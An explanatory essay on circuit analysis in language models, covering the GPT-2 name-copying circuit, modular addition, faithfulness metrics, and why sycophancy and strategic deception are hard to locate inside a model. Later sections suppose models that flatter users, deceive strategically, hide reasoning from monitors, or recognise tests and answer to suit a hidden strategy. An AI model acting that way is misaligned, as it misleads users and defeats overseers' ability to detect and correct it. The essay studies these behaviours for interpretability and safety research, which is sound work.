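# Why Refusal, Sycophancy and Deception Resist Circuit Analysis

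## How circuit analysis works on name-copying and modular addition

Circuit analysis is a method for explaining how a neural network produces a particular behaviour. Researchers choose a behaviour, search for the small set of internal parts and connections that computes it, called the circuit, and then test whether the circuit still produces the behaviour when they disable everything else. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside trained networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), formally defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, in which nodes are components and edges are flows of information.

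Circuit analysis has so far had its clearest successes on small tasks with definite right answers. People who work on AI safety would like equally good explanations of three less well-defined behaviours of chat models: refusal (declining a request), sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear) and deception (trying to make someone believe something false). Cases where the method worked help show why these behaviours might be harder to explain. Two of the best known are a circuit for copying a name in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and the algorithm for modular addition in a tiny network that does nothing else.

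### Inside a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it outputs a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. If one token's logit is d higher than another's, it is e^d times as probable, so a gap of 3 makes it about twenty times as probable.

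Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. If h is the residual stream entering a layer, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

and hands h″ to the next layer. (Real models also rescale the vectors along the way, which these equations leave out.) Because each step is an addition, the final vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the components wrote. Researchers can therefore ask how much one component contributed, which would be a much murkier question in a network that mixed everything together at each step.

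Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a query vector at the position it is writing to, and a key and a value vector at each position it can read from. It puts more weight on positions whose keys better match the query. It then writes a weighted mix of the values into the residual stream. A head "attends to" a word when this weight is large. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. They multiply the vector at that position by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each entry and multiply by a second matrix. Barez and colleagues describe these layers as transforming features and often retrieving stored facts.

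Single neurons in the MLP layers turned out to be awkward units of explanation, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have mostly moved to directions, which are vectors in the network's internal space whose strength tracks or changes a behaviour. The simplest recipe for a direction is a difference of means. Collect the residual-stream vectors from prompts that have some property, collect them again from prompts that lack it, average each group and subtract:

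v = mean(h, property present) − mean(h, property absent).

Projecting a new vector onto v then measures how strongly the property is present. Adding v to the residual stream during a run, which researchers call steering, often pushes the output towards the behaviour. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

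A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns many directions at once. It is trained to rebuild an internal vector h as D·z, where each column of D is a direction, called a feature, and nearly all entries of z are zero. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Some features may play no causal role in the model. The nodes of a circuit can be attention heads, MLP layers, neurons or features. In the name-copying circuit, they are attention heads.

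### Patching between two sentences

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied indirect object identification. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A three-step rule is enough to solve the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The score is the logit difference, logit(Mary) − logit(John). Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

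Scoring the logit difference between the two names has advantages over scoring the probability of "Mary". Some parts of the model only raise the chance that the next word is a name, and their effect cancels in the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also point out that the logit difference is nearly linear in the residual stream, so the contributions of separate components roughly add up. One weakness is that the score also rises when a change hurts the wrong answer without helping the right one.

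The main tool for finding the responsible parts is activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run with its value from another run. The other run uses a similar sentence with a different answer. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) change one word so that the sentence ends "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer becomes "John".

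1. Run the model on the original sentence and save the output of every attention head. This is the clean run.
2. Run the model on the altered sentence and record the score, still computed as Mary minus John. This is the corrupted run, and its score should be negative.
3. Run the altered sentence again, but overwrite one head's output with the value saved from the clean run. All later layers recompute from there.
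4. See how far the score has moved back towards its clean value. Repeat for each of the model's 144 heads.

If swapping a head between the two runs changes the score a lot, that head carries information about which name occurs twice, since the two sentences differ in nothing else. Parts of the model that register that the text is English, or that a name should come next, hold roughly the same values in both runs, so swapping them has little effect. This is a strength if the experimenter has chosen the pair well, but it also means that the choice of pair partly determines what the search can find.

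The swap can also go the other way, with corrupted values pasted into the clean run to see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Pasting clean values into the corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while pasting corrupted values into the clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Suppose a later component needs signals from both A and B. Restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still wrong, but breaking A alone ruins the output. If either signal is enough, restoring A works, but breaking A has no visible effect because B's signal is still intact. A search in one direction can therefore miss parts that a search in the other would find.

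Patching heads one at a time is not enough in practice. When Zhang and Nanda applied the four steps above to name-copying, with the logit difference as the score, they detected only one of the three main copying heads. Wang and colleagues had got further with path patching, a finer version that changes only what a head sends to one chosen destination. They started at the output, found the heads that write directly to the logits, then looked for the heads that influence those, and so on back towards the input.

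### The heads that copy the name

The main parts of the circuit are three groups of attention heads that act in sequence. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has already occurred, and where. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) read that signal and pass it into the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to either "John". The name mover heads instead attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

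Wang and colleagues tested these descriptions separately. The name movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. To check that these heads copy, the researchers simulated each head's output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The signal about the repeated name mostly carries its position and, to a lesser extent, the name itself. Altering the position signal in the heads that detect the repetition reduced performance almost as much as altering the output of the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not the positions reduced it less than 8% as much.

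The complete circuit is more complicated than the three-step rule. It contains 26 heads in seven classes, or 1.1% of all the combinations of a head and a token position. Besides the groups above, it includes previous token heads and induction heads, which together provide a second way to detect the repetition. Negative name movers make the correct name less likely, and the researchers guess that this limits the damage when the model is wrong. The researchers discovered the last class, backup name movers, by accident when they disabled all the name mover heads at once. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, some of which had been doing rather different things, had taken over the copying.

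This explanation correctly predicted a way to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause errors. The researchers tested this by inserting a short sentence about Mary having a good day between the two clauses. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from under 1%. An extra sentence about John instead left the error rate at 0.4%, so the errors are unlikely to come merely from adding a sentence. The researchers concede that someone could have come up with such sentences without knowing the circuit.

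### Scoring a circuit

Even if every part of a circuit matters, the parts together may not account for the behaviour. Researchers test this mainly with two ratios, both based on a score m, which here is the logit difference averaged over many sentences. For "circuit only", they run the model on clean sentences but replace everything outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted run. For "circuit ablated", they corrupt the circuit and leave the rest of the model alone.

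Faithfulness: F = [m(circuit only) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

Necessity: N = [m(clean) − m(circuit ablated)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

F is the share of the clean-to-corrupted difference that the circuit recovers on its own, and N is the share lost when the circuit is removed. Both equal 1 for a perfect circuit.

Suppose the clean sentences score 5, the corrupted ones score −3, and the circuit alone scores 4. The full difference is 5 − (−3) = 8, and the circuit recovers 4 − (−3) = 7 of it, so F = 7/8 = 87.5%. If corrupting the circuit lowers the clean score to −1, N = (5 + 1)/8 = 75%, and the remaining quarter of the effect must come from parts outside the circuit.

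This form of F comes from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), where Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov needed a common scale for six tasks with different scores. It is still the standard. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition whose organisers ranked circuit-finding methods by the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The names for necessity vary more. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses "completeness", which equals 1 − N, so its ideal value is zero. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the model's accuracy when only the parts outside the circuit are kept, which should also be near zero.

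Wang and colleagues report that the name-copying circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. This figure resembles the one in the worked example by coincidence, and they calculated it differently. Their circuit scored 0.46 below the model's 3.56, and they divided the circuit's score by the model's without subtracting a corrupted baseline. With the invented numbers above, that method would give 4/5, or 80%, for the example's circuit. The two calculations agree when the corrupted score is zero, and some ways of corrupting the sentence bring it close to zero. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves John and Mary about equally likely. Wang and colleagues replaced the parts outside their circuit with averages taken over sentences with three unrelated names.

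The 87% figure depends on how the rest of the network is disabled. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recomputed it using other reasonable methods and got results ranging from much lower values to medians well above 100%, with wide variation between individual prompts. Scores can exceed 100% because a circuit that omits heads working against the right answer can outperform the full model.

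More than one circuit can also be highly faithful. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads, and it matched the model's score about as well as the full circuit did. The difference emerged only when they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. The smaller circuit then scored well below the model because it lacked the model's backup heads. Even the full circuit failed the hardest version of this test. A search for the most damaging sets of heads to remove found gaps of up to 3.09 between circuit and model, nearly as large as the model's entire score.

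Necessity scores can also understate a component's importance when the model has backup components. If the candidate circuit were the name movers alone, N would be about 5% (with a corrupted score near zero), because disabling them lowered the score by only 5%, even though these heads normally do the copying.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is clock arithmetic, in which the numbers run from 0 to p − 1 and then start again. With p = 113, the sum of 100 and 20 is 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to take two numbers a and b and output c = a + b mod 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible inputs, which it first memorised. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, it abruptly began to get the other inputs right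 too, a delayed kind of learning called grokking. This meant it had learned some general procedure, which the researchers then had to identify.

The answer is that it adds angles. The network places each number on a circle and turns addition into rotation, in four steps.

1. The embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, maps a and b to sin(wa), cos(wa), sin(wb) and cos(wb), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. The network uses five frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
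2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these together to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights rotate back by c:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)
4. The logit of c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the five frequencies.

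A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. For all five frequencies, that happens exactly when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the logits peak at c = a + b mod 113. The wrap-around needs no separate step, because adding 113 to a number moves it k full turns around the circle, back to the same point.

The model uses five frequencies rather than one because a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. At k = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 has an angle of 14 × 8 = 112 steps out of 113, one step short of a complete turn, so its cosine is 0.998. At k = 35, the same error lands almost on the opposite side of the circle, with a cosine of −0.99. Adding all five cosines with equal weights gives the answer that is off by 8 a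 score of about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right one.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account more closely than anyone has managed for name-copying. Of the 512 neurons, 433 follow a simple formula in a single frequency. The sum of cosines in step 4 accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's logits, and replacing the logits with this sum lowered the prediction error on unseen pairs. The researchers then asked the two questions behind F and N about frequencies instead of heads. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the error much larger, while deleting everything except the five cut it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) that carry the sums from the neurons to the output, the network did worse than uniform guessing. The result holds for this network and its close relatives, but other researchers later found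 a second algorithm in other networks trained on the same task.

### Conditions common to both cases

Both analyses started from a rule known in advance. Anyone can work out the right answer to a sentence about John and Mary, or to 100 + 20 mod 113, before running the model, and everyone will agree on it. Knowing the rule doesn't reveal the mechanism, such as the network's use of cosines to add, but it narrows the search. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows how the wrong coordinates can hide a mechanism. Networks trained on modular *multiplication* seemed to use a dense, unreadable algorithm when people analysed them with the frequencies that suit addition. In coordinates that suit multiplication, the structure became sparse, and the network turned out to convert multiplication into addition using discrete logarithms, the modular counterpart of ordinary logarithms.

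The inputs also come in near-identical pairs. Changing one name in the sentence changes the answer, and 100 + 21 differs from 100 + 20 in one token, so any change inside the model has few possible causes. The answer is a single token, so one number at one position measures success. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of GPT-2 small, gives much the same reasons for choosing name-copying: the right answer is one token, the template varies in controlled ways, and there is an existing circuit to compare with.

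The family of prompts is narrow as well. Wang and colleagues generated theirs from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. For modular addition, the researchers could list every possible input. In both cases the work produced a candidate algorithm specific enough to be proved wrong. For name-copying, "find the repeated name and suppress it" predicts how a second "Mary" will change the model's output. For modular addition, a sum of cosines predicts each of the 113 logits for each of the 12,769 inputs.

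Refusal, sycophancy and deception are arguably harder targets because they lack some of these conditions. First, their labels depend on context and intent. The same false sentence is a lie only if the model represents it as false, so no rule applied to the text alone can distinguish lies from mistakes. Second, these behaviors appear across very different prompts and often unfold over a whole reply, whereas most current circuit methods, as Barez and colleagues note, explain the choice of one specific token. Third, there is no known true mechanism to compare a circuit with, so a high-scoring circuit may still be the wrong explanation. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) still traces both refusal and sycophancy through a language model, with the caveat that its search returns one high-scoring graph rather than a unique circuit.

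## What makes a behaviour depend on context and intent

A circuit analysis starts with a decision about what counts as the behaviour. In an algorithmic task, a known rule applied to the input fixes the correct output, so the decision fits on one line:

y = f(x)

Here x is the prompt, f is the rule and y is the correct answer. Anyone can mark the model's answer from the prompt alone, without knowing anything about the model.

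Behaviours such as sycophancy and deception are intent-defined, because the labels describe why a model wrote a reply. Whether they apply depends on what the model would have written in other circumstances and on what it internally represents as true. Neither the prompt nor the reply contains that information.

### The same reply from three models

Suppose a user writes, "I'm fairly sure Istanbul is the capital of Turkey", and a chat model replies, "Yes, you're right." (The capital is Ankara.) At least three different models could have written this. A mistaken model holds that Istanbul is the capital. An agreeable model would have said yes to any city. A strategic model holds that the capital is Ankara, and agrees because it wants the user's approval. The three come apart only when the user does something else:

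| What the user does | Mistaken model | Agreeable model | Strategic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the capital is Istanbul | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| Says the capital is Ankara | Disagrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| Asks for the capital without giving an opinion | Istanbul | Could be either | Ankara |
| Says Istanbul, and adds that they admire people who correct them | Agrees | Agrees | Corrects the user |

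Each new variation rules out some explanations of the "yes" and leaves others. Some tests of sycophancy ask the question from both sides, which exposes the mistaken model in the second row but can't separate the agreeable model from the strategic one. To separate those two, the tester has to change what the model stands to gain. Even the last row isn't conclusive, because a model might have learned a habit of correcting people who ask for correction, with no aim behind it.

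Whether a claim is true also doesn't determine whether agreeing with it is sycophantic. If a user says the capital of Turkey is Ankara, a model that agrees with whatever users say will answer "yes", which is accurate but still sycophantic.

This matters when searching for a circuit. On the original prompt, the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" is high for all three models. A search guided by that difference would find whatever produces the "Yes", which in the mistaken model might be the ordinary mechanism for recalling a capital city.

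### One refusal in several forms

Refusal poses the opposite problem, since a single behaviour can appear as very different text. Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbour's front door without a key. One model apologises and says it can't help. Another discusses the history of locks and recommends a locksmith. A third explains in accurate detail how a pin-tumbler lock works, but deliberately leaves out the one step the user needs. All three refuse, but their replies share few words and start with different tokens.

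A partial answer is hard to label from the text alone, because a model that couldn't supply the missing step might write the same thing. Before calling it a refusal, a researcher has to show that the model could have supplied the step, perhaps by eliciting it with another prompt.

A response can contain the usual words of a refusal without refusing anything. If a user wants an English translation of "Lo siento, no puedo ayudarte", the helpful answer is "I'm sorry, I can't help you." A score based on apologetic openings would count this translation as a refusal and miss refusals that don't open with an apology.

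### Intentional and algorithmic descriptions

Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, argue that labels of this kind pose a problem for interpretability that finding more circuits won't solve by itself. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. A model that can plan and can tell when people are watching it might behave well in every test, so many researchers hope to detect deception by looking inside the model. Angelou and Smith reply that deception is an intentional description, while interpretability provides algorithmic ones, and that researchers have paid too little attention to how the two connect.

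"Intentional" has its philosophical sense here. It describes mental states that are about something, such as a desire or the belief that it is raining, whether or not anyone acts on purpose. Strategic deception involves beliefs about the consequences of one's actions and about what other people think, and the deceiver acts differently when those beliefs change. Angelou and Smith compare it to someone stealing only when they believe that nobody is watching. A camouflaged animal also misleads others, but it needn't have any beliefs about them.

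The algorithmic side of the distinction comes from David Marr, who studied vision in brains and computers. Marr (1982) explains it with a supermarket cash register, which one can describe at three levels. The top level is what the machine computes and why. It adds prices, and it adds them because of some things that shoppers take for granted:

- Buying nothing costs nothing.
- The order of the goods doesn't change the total.
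- Paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together.
- Returning an item for a refund cancels its price.

Marr notes that these conditions together define addition. The middle level is how the machine represents numbers, such as in decimal digits, and the algorithm it uses to add them, such as working from right to left and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the cash register. Marr thought that the levels were only loosely connected and that an explanation had to address the right one. He wrote that trying to understand perception from neurons alone is like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers.

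Modular addition fits this scheme well. Arithmetic modulo 113 is the top level, and adding angles on a circle is the algorithm beneath it. Sycophancy has no comparable top level. Nobody has found conditions that define it as Marr's four conditions define addition, and the obvious candidates all refer to what the model believes or would have said.

For the intentional side, Angelou and Smith draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes the thing will do what it was designed to do. People can therefore predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and want,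 given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, Dennett predicts that a chess computer won't take your knight because it knows it would then lose its rook.

On Dennett's account, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in abundance really does have beliefs. This does not include a lectern. One can predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it wants to be where it is, but everyone already knew that it would, so the supposition adds nothing. Attributing beliefs and desires to people, animals and chess computers greatly improves our predictions of what they will do.

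Dennett also thinks that intentional descriptions capture something real. He imagines Martians who can predict from physics every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed a real pattern. The replies about the neighbour's door form such a pattern because they are different strings of text that all leave the user without the instructions.

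Dennett's essay distinguishes two empirical claims. The first, which he considers beyond doubt, is that intentional descriptions pick out real patterns in behaviour. The second is that a roughly matching pattern inside the head produces the behaviour. He expects some loose version of the second claim to prove correct for people, but he warns against treating it as obvious. A model could therefore deceive its users without containing a deception circuit.

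He also allows that there is sometimes no fact about what a person believes, as when they seem to hold contradictory beliefs. Models may present many such cases. If a model answers Istanbul under one phrasing of a question and Ankara under another, there may be no fact about which answer it takes to be true, and so no fact about whether its "yes" was a lie.

Angelou and Smith leave open whether language models really have beliefs. Their argument requires only that we can often predict what a model will do by describing what it "knows" or "wants".

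### What inside a model might match an intention

The most convenient possibility is that one internal variable matches one intentional state, which Angelou and Smith call a simple correspondence. Their example is the refusal direction, a vector that reliably triggers refusal. Measuring that one quantity would then show whether the model has decided to refuse. They think that much of the work on sparse autoencoders implicitly assumes that beliefs and knowledge will likewise have their own features. If this held for deception, a detector would only need to measure the right variable.

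Another possibility is that an intentional state breaks down into simpler intentional states, and those into simpler ones still, until each has a simple correspondence. This is Angelou and Smith's working hypothesis about strategic deception. They list capabilities that it probably draws on:

- a model of the world, including what other agents think and how they will react
- a model of itself, including whether it is in training, under test or in use
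- a model of the user's preferences and personal details
- the pursuit of a goal over a long period, which seems to need something like memory
- reasoning that it can hide from whoever is monitoring it

The behaviour has to depend on the world model, so a model trained to say the sky is green whatever the circumstances isn't strategically deceptive. The world model needn't be accurate, since a deceiver can act on a false prediction.

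Most of the capabilities on this list occur all the time, so researchers can study them without waiting for examples of a model scheming against its developers. They can already study how a model represents its user, and Angelou and Smith suggest training classifiers for any capability whose mechanism proves too hard to understand. But honest behaviour uses most of the same capabilities. A good tutor keeps track of what the student believes, predicts how the student will react and pursues a goal over many lessons. Such detectors would also flag honest tutoring, so researchers would still have to explain what is distinctive about how these capabilities combine in deception.

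Representations may also be redundant. A model might store one fact in three slightly different ways and use whichever suits the wording of the question, or have spare mechanisms that do the same job. This redundancy can be misleading. In the name-copying circuit, other heads took over when researchers disabled the name movers. If a belief has several copies, researchers have no single variable to read, and silencing one copy may change nothing.

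Finally, an intention may not correspond to any part of the model. Some systems are irreducible, meaning that no method can predict them much faster than running them. Angelou and Smith mention turbulence and the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A five-cell pattern called a glider travels diagonally across this grid. Knowing about gliders helps predict what the grid will do, but the rules don't include them, and no cell or group of cells stays with the glider as it moves. An intention might be a stable pattern of this kind. Angelou and Smith call such states tacit.

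### What a chess program knows

Their other example of a tacit state is a chess-playing machine, which Smith had discussed earlier in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, combines a network that estimates how good a position is with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it plays move A instead of a weaker move B. If the network's own estimate favours A, a researcher can read the preference off that estimate. But AlphaZero might instead have chosen A because a search 200 moves deep led to better positions on average. It still makes sense to say that AlphaZero knows A is better, but the reason for the choice lies in the whole search, and the machine may not represent it in any one place.

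Smith admits he would be surprised to find a literal tree search in the weights of a language model. The example shows that tacit knowledge is possible but leaves open how common it is. In a footnote, he adds that some variable presumably records the choice of A over B, and mentions the refusal direction as an example. Such a variable represents the decision but not the reasons for it. A researcher who finds it may be able to predict or even cause a refusal without knowing how the model judged the request.

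A useful description of a program's behaviour may not match anything in its mechanism. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) begins with Dennett's story about a programmer who said that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because an opponent could usually chase the queen around the board. Yet according to Dennett, the program contained nothing that meant "I should get my queen out early".

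Cummins describes several ways this could happen. The program might consider its least valuable pieces first and move on to the next piece whenever it finds no acceptable move. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it will pass over the lesser pieces and reach the queen too soon. Or it might open with poor tactics that good opponents exploit by drawing the queen out, so early queen moves are really the opponent's goal. Or the program might simply execute a rule to move the queen early, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. Cummins disagrees with Dennett about how to describe this last program. He says it doesn't believe anything about moving its queen early, because it never represents the rule in a form it could reason with or test against evidence.

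Someone who searched these programs for a representation of the goal "queen out early" would not find one, but they could still discover why the queen comes out. In the program that overvalues aggression, lowering the weight on aggression would probably fix the fault. So an intentional state can have a useful causal explanation even if no part of the program matches it, although the explanation here would be about aggression and the order of search rather than queens.

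### Ryle's visitor to Oxford

Angelou and Smith suggest that looking for the algorithmic counterpart of an intention may be a category mistake. The term comes from Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), in which a foreign visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the University is, as if it were another building rather than the way those things work together. A researcher who maps a model's heads and features and then asks which of them is the deception might be making the same mistake.

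Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, thinks Ryle was targeting exactly this kind of error, which few people can avoid even though everybody scoffs at it once it is spelled out. Smith's earlier essay makes a similar complaint about interpretability. Many researchers would probably not claim that every concept in a model has its own readable direction, but a plan to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one relies on something very close to that claim.

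In Ryle's analogy, the University still admits students through particular offices, and admissions would stop if those offices closed. Similarly, a deceptive reply could depend heavily on a few attention heads even if none of them "is" the deception. A circuit claim requires only this kind of dependence, so Ryle's point is a stronger objection to the idea of a single deception variable than to circuits in general.

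### Objections and replies

Readers made similar points in the comments on the post, and both authors replied. One reader noted that at least one intentional state, refusal, already has a useful internal representation. They also cited evidence that models evaluate whether a statement is true separately from deciding whether to lie about it. Researchers could therefore make progress on particular states without a general theory of how intentions relate to algorithms. The reader also found "category mistake" too strong, because some algorithm in the machine recognises good chess moves, even if nobody can describe it simply. In the worst case that algorithm is the entire network, so showing that only half the network matters would be progress.

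Smith replied that they didn't disagree very much. He accepted that some intentional states may have simple correspondences, but objected to the assumption that all of them will. He also didn't think researchers need a complete theory before they start. He still held that if only the whole network implements a state, it is a category mistake to look for the part or circuit that implements it. Angelou added that the mistake lies in expecting a "nice simple description". She wrote that even if every safety-relevant state had a single counterpart, researchers might not find them all before models became capable of carrying out a deceptive plan.

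The reader then proposed a way around the problem. If "the model believes X" does correspond to something simple inside the model, a detector could look for cases where the model believes X and says the opposite. That would catch intentional lying, and if strategic deception is always a form of lying, a model that never lies is never strategically deceptive.

Smith thought this was the right sort of plan but doubted two of its steps. Researchers may be able to look up a stored fact such as "Paris is in France" in a model. It is much less clear that the model stores "this safeguard is adequate" or "this program has no security flaws", which it may have to work out as it responds. A detector would also have to identify which belief is relevant to each sentence the model writes. Smith also doubted that lying covers all the cases. A model might predict what someone wants to hear and output it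 without forming a belief about whether it is true. The agreeable model in the Istanbul example could be doing this, and a detector that compares beliefs with statements would then have no belief to compare. The reader agreed that such cases could exist, but thought it equally possible that models represent the truth even when it has little influence on their output.

Another reader objected to the claim that researchers would still lack a reliable detector even with many more interpretability results. The reader argued that imperfect methods of catching deception could be very valuable, and that the post hadn't shown that these methods must wait. Smith conceded that the claim was possibly overconfident, and that perhaps he should have given more weight to the chance that deception has a simple correspondence. He said he had mostly been thinking of attempts to find "the deception circuit"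 or "the deception representation". A supervised probe, a classifier that researchers train on a model's internal values using labelled examples, might not need a theory of the correspondence. But someone has to label the examples, usually by looking at behaviour, and labelling one as a lie involves a claim about what the model believes.

With these concessions, the post no longer gives much reason to think that deception detectors are impossible, but it is still a good argument against assuming that a deception circuit exists. A probe can work by responding to something that usually accompanies deception, whereas a circuit is supposed to explain how the model produces the behaviour, so identifying one requires an account of which internal steps amount to deceiving.

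### Whether "indirect object" is any different

A further objection, which could undermine the whole contrast, is that "indirect object" is also a human description. Grammarians invented the category, and GPT-2 small contains nothing with that label. Its name-copying circuit works by suppressing the repeated name. Circuit analysis worked despite this gap between the researchers' description and the model's mechanism.

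Many mechanisms could produce deception, but the same is true of addition. Marr points out that one can represent numbers in many ways, and that each representation usually allows several algorithms. Different networks have learned different algorithms for modular addition. Circuit analysis has still worked on arithmetic, so multiple implementations don't by themselves make it hopeless.

Both halves of the objection are correct, and they defeat the simple version of the argument, which says that human concepts are just too far from the model's mechanisms. But people still assign the labels differently. Even if the task takes its name from grammar, the sentence alone determines the right answer. To decide whether a "yes" is sycophantic or deceptive, researchers need facts about the model they are trying to explain. This reasoning can become circular, because a researcher may need to know what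 the model believes to label the examples, and may need labelled examples to find where the model represents its beliefs.

Often there is a way out of the circle. Dennett's account lets people attribute beliefs from behaviour, without opening the head. A researcher can ask the model for the capital of Turkey with no opinion in the prompt and treat its answer as evidence of what it takes to be true. They can then define the behaviour over a group of prompts instead of one. Let x₊ be the prompt in which the user asserts a claim, x₋ the prompt in which the user denies it, and r(x) the model's reply to x. A crude definition of sycophancy is:

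r(x₊) agrees with the user, and r(x₋) agrees with the user.

Anyone can apply this rule, but they need the model's replies as well as the prompts. It doesn't mention beliefs, and it counts both the strategic model and the agreeable one as sycophantic, which may be acceptable for some purposes. Researchers can therefore remove part of what makes a behaviour intent-defined by choosing a narrower definition, but they then explain something narrower.

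The method depends on the model answering the extra prompts with the same intent as the original. There's no particular reason to doubt this with the agreeable model. But a strategic deceiver might recognise a neutral question about capitals as a test and give whatever answer serves its strategy, in which case asking more questions would help less.

### How much each behaviour depends on hidden states

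Of the three behaviours, refusal depends least on hidden states. A reader who has the request and the reply can usually tell whether the model declined, however it phrased the answer. The exceptions are cases like the missing step in the lock instructions, where the reader has to know what the model could have done. Leaving something out while presenting the answer as complete is close to deception.

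Sycophancy depends more on context and intent. A reader can't recognise it from a single exchange, because sincere agreement looks the same. At least one more prompt is needed to show that the model's answer follows the user's opinion. If the definition also requires the answer to contradict what the model represents as true, researchers have to determine that too. Angelou and Smith nevertheless distinguish sycophancy from strategic deception. They say that a purely sycophantic model gives a wrong answer because of its training and can't adapt its behaviour when the situation calls for it.

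Of the three behaviours, strategic deception depends most on hidden states. A claim is strategically deceptive only if the model believes it is false, expects the listener to believe it, and makes it to bring something about. If any one of these conditions changes, the same sentence becomes a mistake, a joke or a line in a play. Smith and Chughtai (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Finding a direction that controls refusal is therefore weak evidence that one controls deception, since refusal was always the most likely of the three to correspond to something simple inside the model.

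## Choosing the comparison prompts and the score

Activation patching can only find parts of a model whose activations differ between the clean and corrupted runs, and it ranks those parts by how much they change a chosen score. The resulting circuit therefore depends on the comparison prompts and the score. Both choices are easy to justify for name-copying, but refusal and sycophancy allow many reasonable choices, which can lead to quite different circuits.

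### What changing a name isolates

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the findings depend on which prompt the researcher compares it with. Patching in values from an Italian translation locates the parts of the model that record the language. Patching in values from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark and recall facts about it. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" locates the parts that determine which fact the model recalls.

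Name-copying allows finer distinctions. If the original sentence mentions John, then Mary, then John again, the answer is Mary, the second name. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter it, including these:

| Names in the altered sentence | Right answer | What the comparison traces |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | John, the first name | The answer's name and its position |
| Mary, John, Mary | John, the second name | The answer's name only |
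| John, Mary, Alice | None | Whether any name occurs twice |

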